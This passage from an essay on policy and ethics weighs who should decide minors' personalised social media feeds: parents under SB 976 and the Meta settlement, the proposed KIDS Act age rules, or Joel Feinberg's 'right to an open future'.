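Nearly all these cases concern minors, the group to whom a standard based on reflection is hardest to apply. A ten-year-old can reflect a little and a 17-year-old much more, but both are still forming the values they would use to judge their feeds. Adults reflect badly too, so minors differ only in degree, but the difference is large enough to raise the question of who should judge a child's feed.

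American law mostly leaves decisions about children's use of feeds to their parents, who can consent to a personalised feed under SB 976 and lift the time limits under the Meta settlement. Parents often know what keeps their child awake, and they care about the child's future in a way that a platform doesn't. But they rarely see the feed, and the Commission doubts that parental controls work well, because setting them up takes time and skill. A parent may also refuse consent for reasons the child would reject on reflection. For example, hostile parents might turn off a gay teenager's feed because it makes him feel less alone.

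The proposed KIDS Act would leave families less discretion. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, reports that platforms couldn't offer accounts to children under 13, and that those aged 13 to 15 could use only "mini accounts" created by their guardians, with an hour of screen time a day. A fixed age is easy to apply, but it ignores differences in judgement between children of the same age.

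Another possibility is to ask what the child will think as an adult. This respects the child's own judgement, but the answer comes too late to protect them, and the feed may have helped shape the adult who gives it.

In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should protect the choices children will want to make for themselves later. Applied to feeds, this would give priority to what a 13-year-old needs in order to judge for herself later, such as sleep, schooling, friends and some experience of life outside the app. Nobody would have to guess whether she will one day be glad of her taste in videos. A block on overnight use is easy to justify on this basis, but a ban on every personalised feed is harder, because children also find interests and friends through them.
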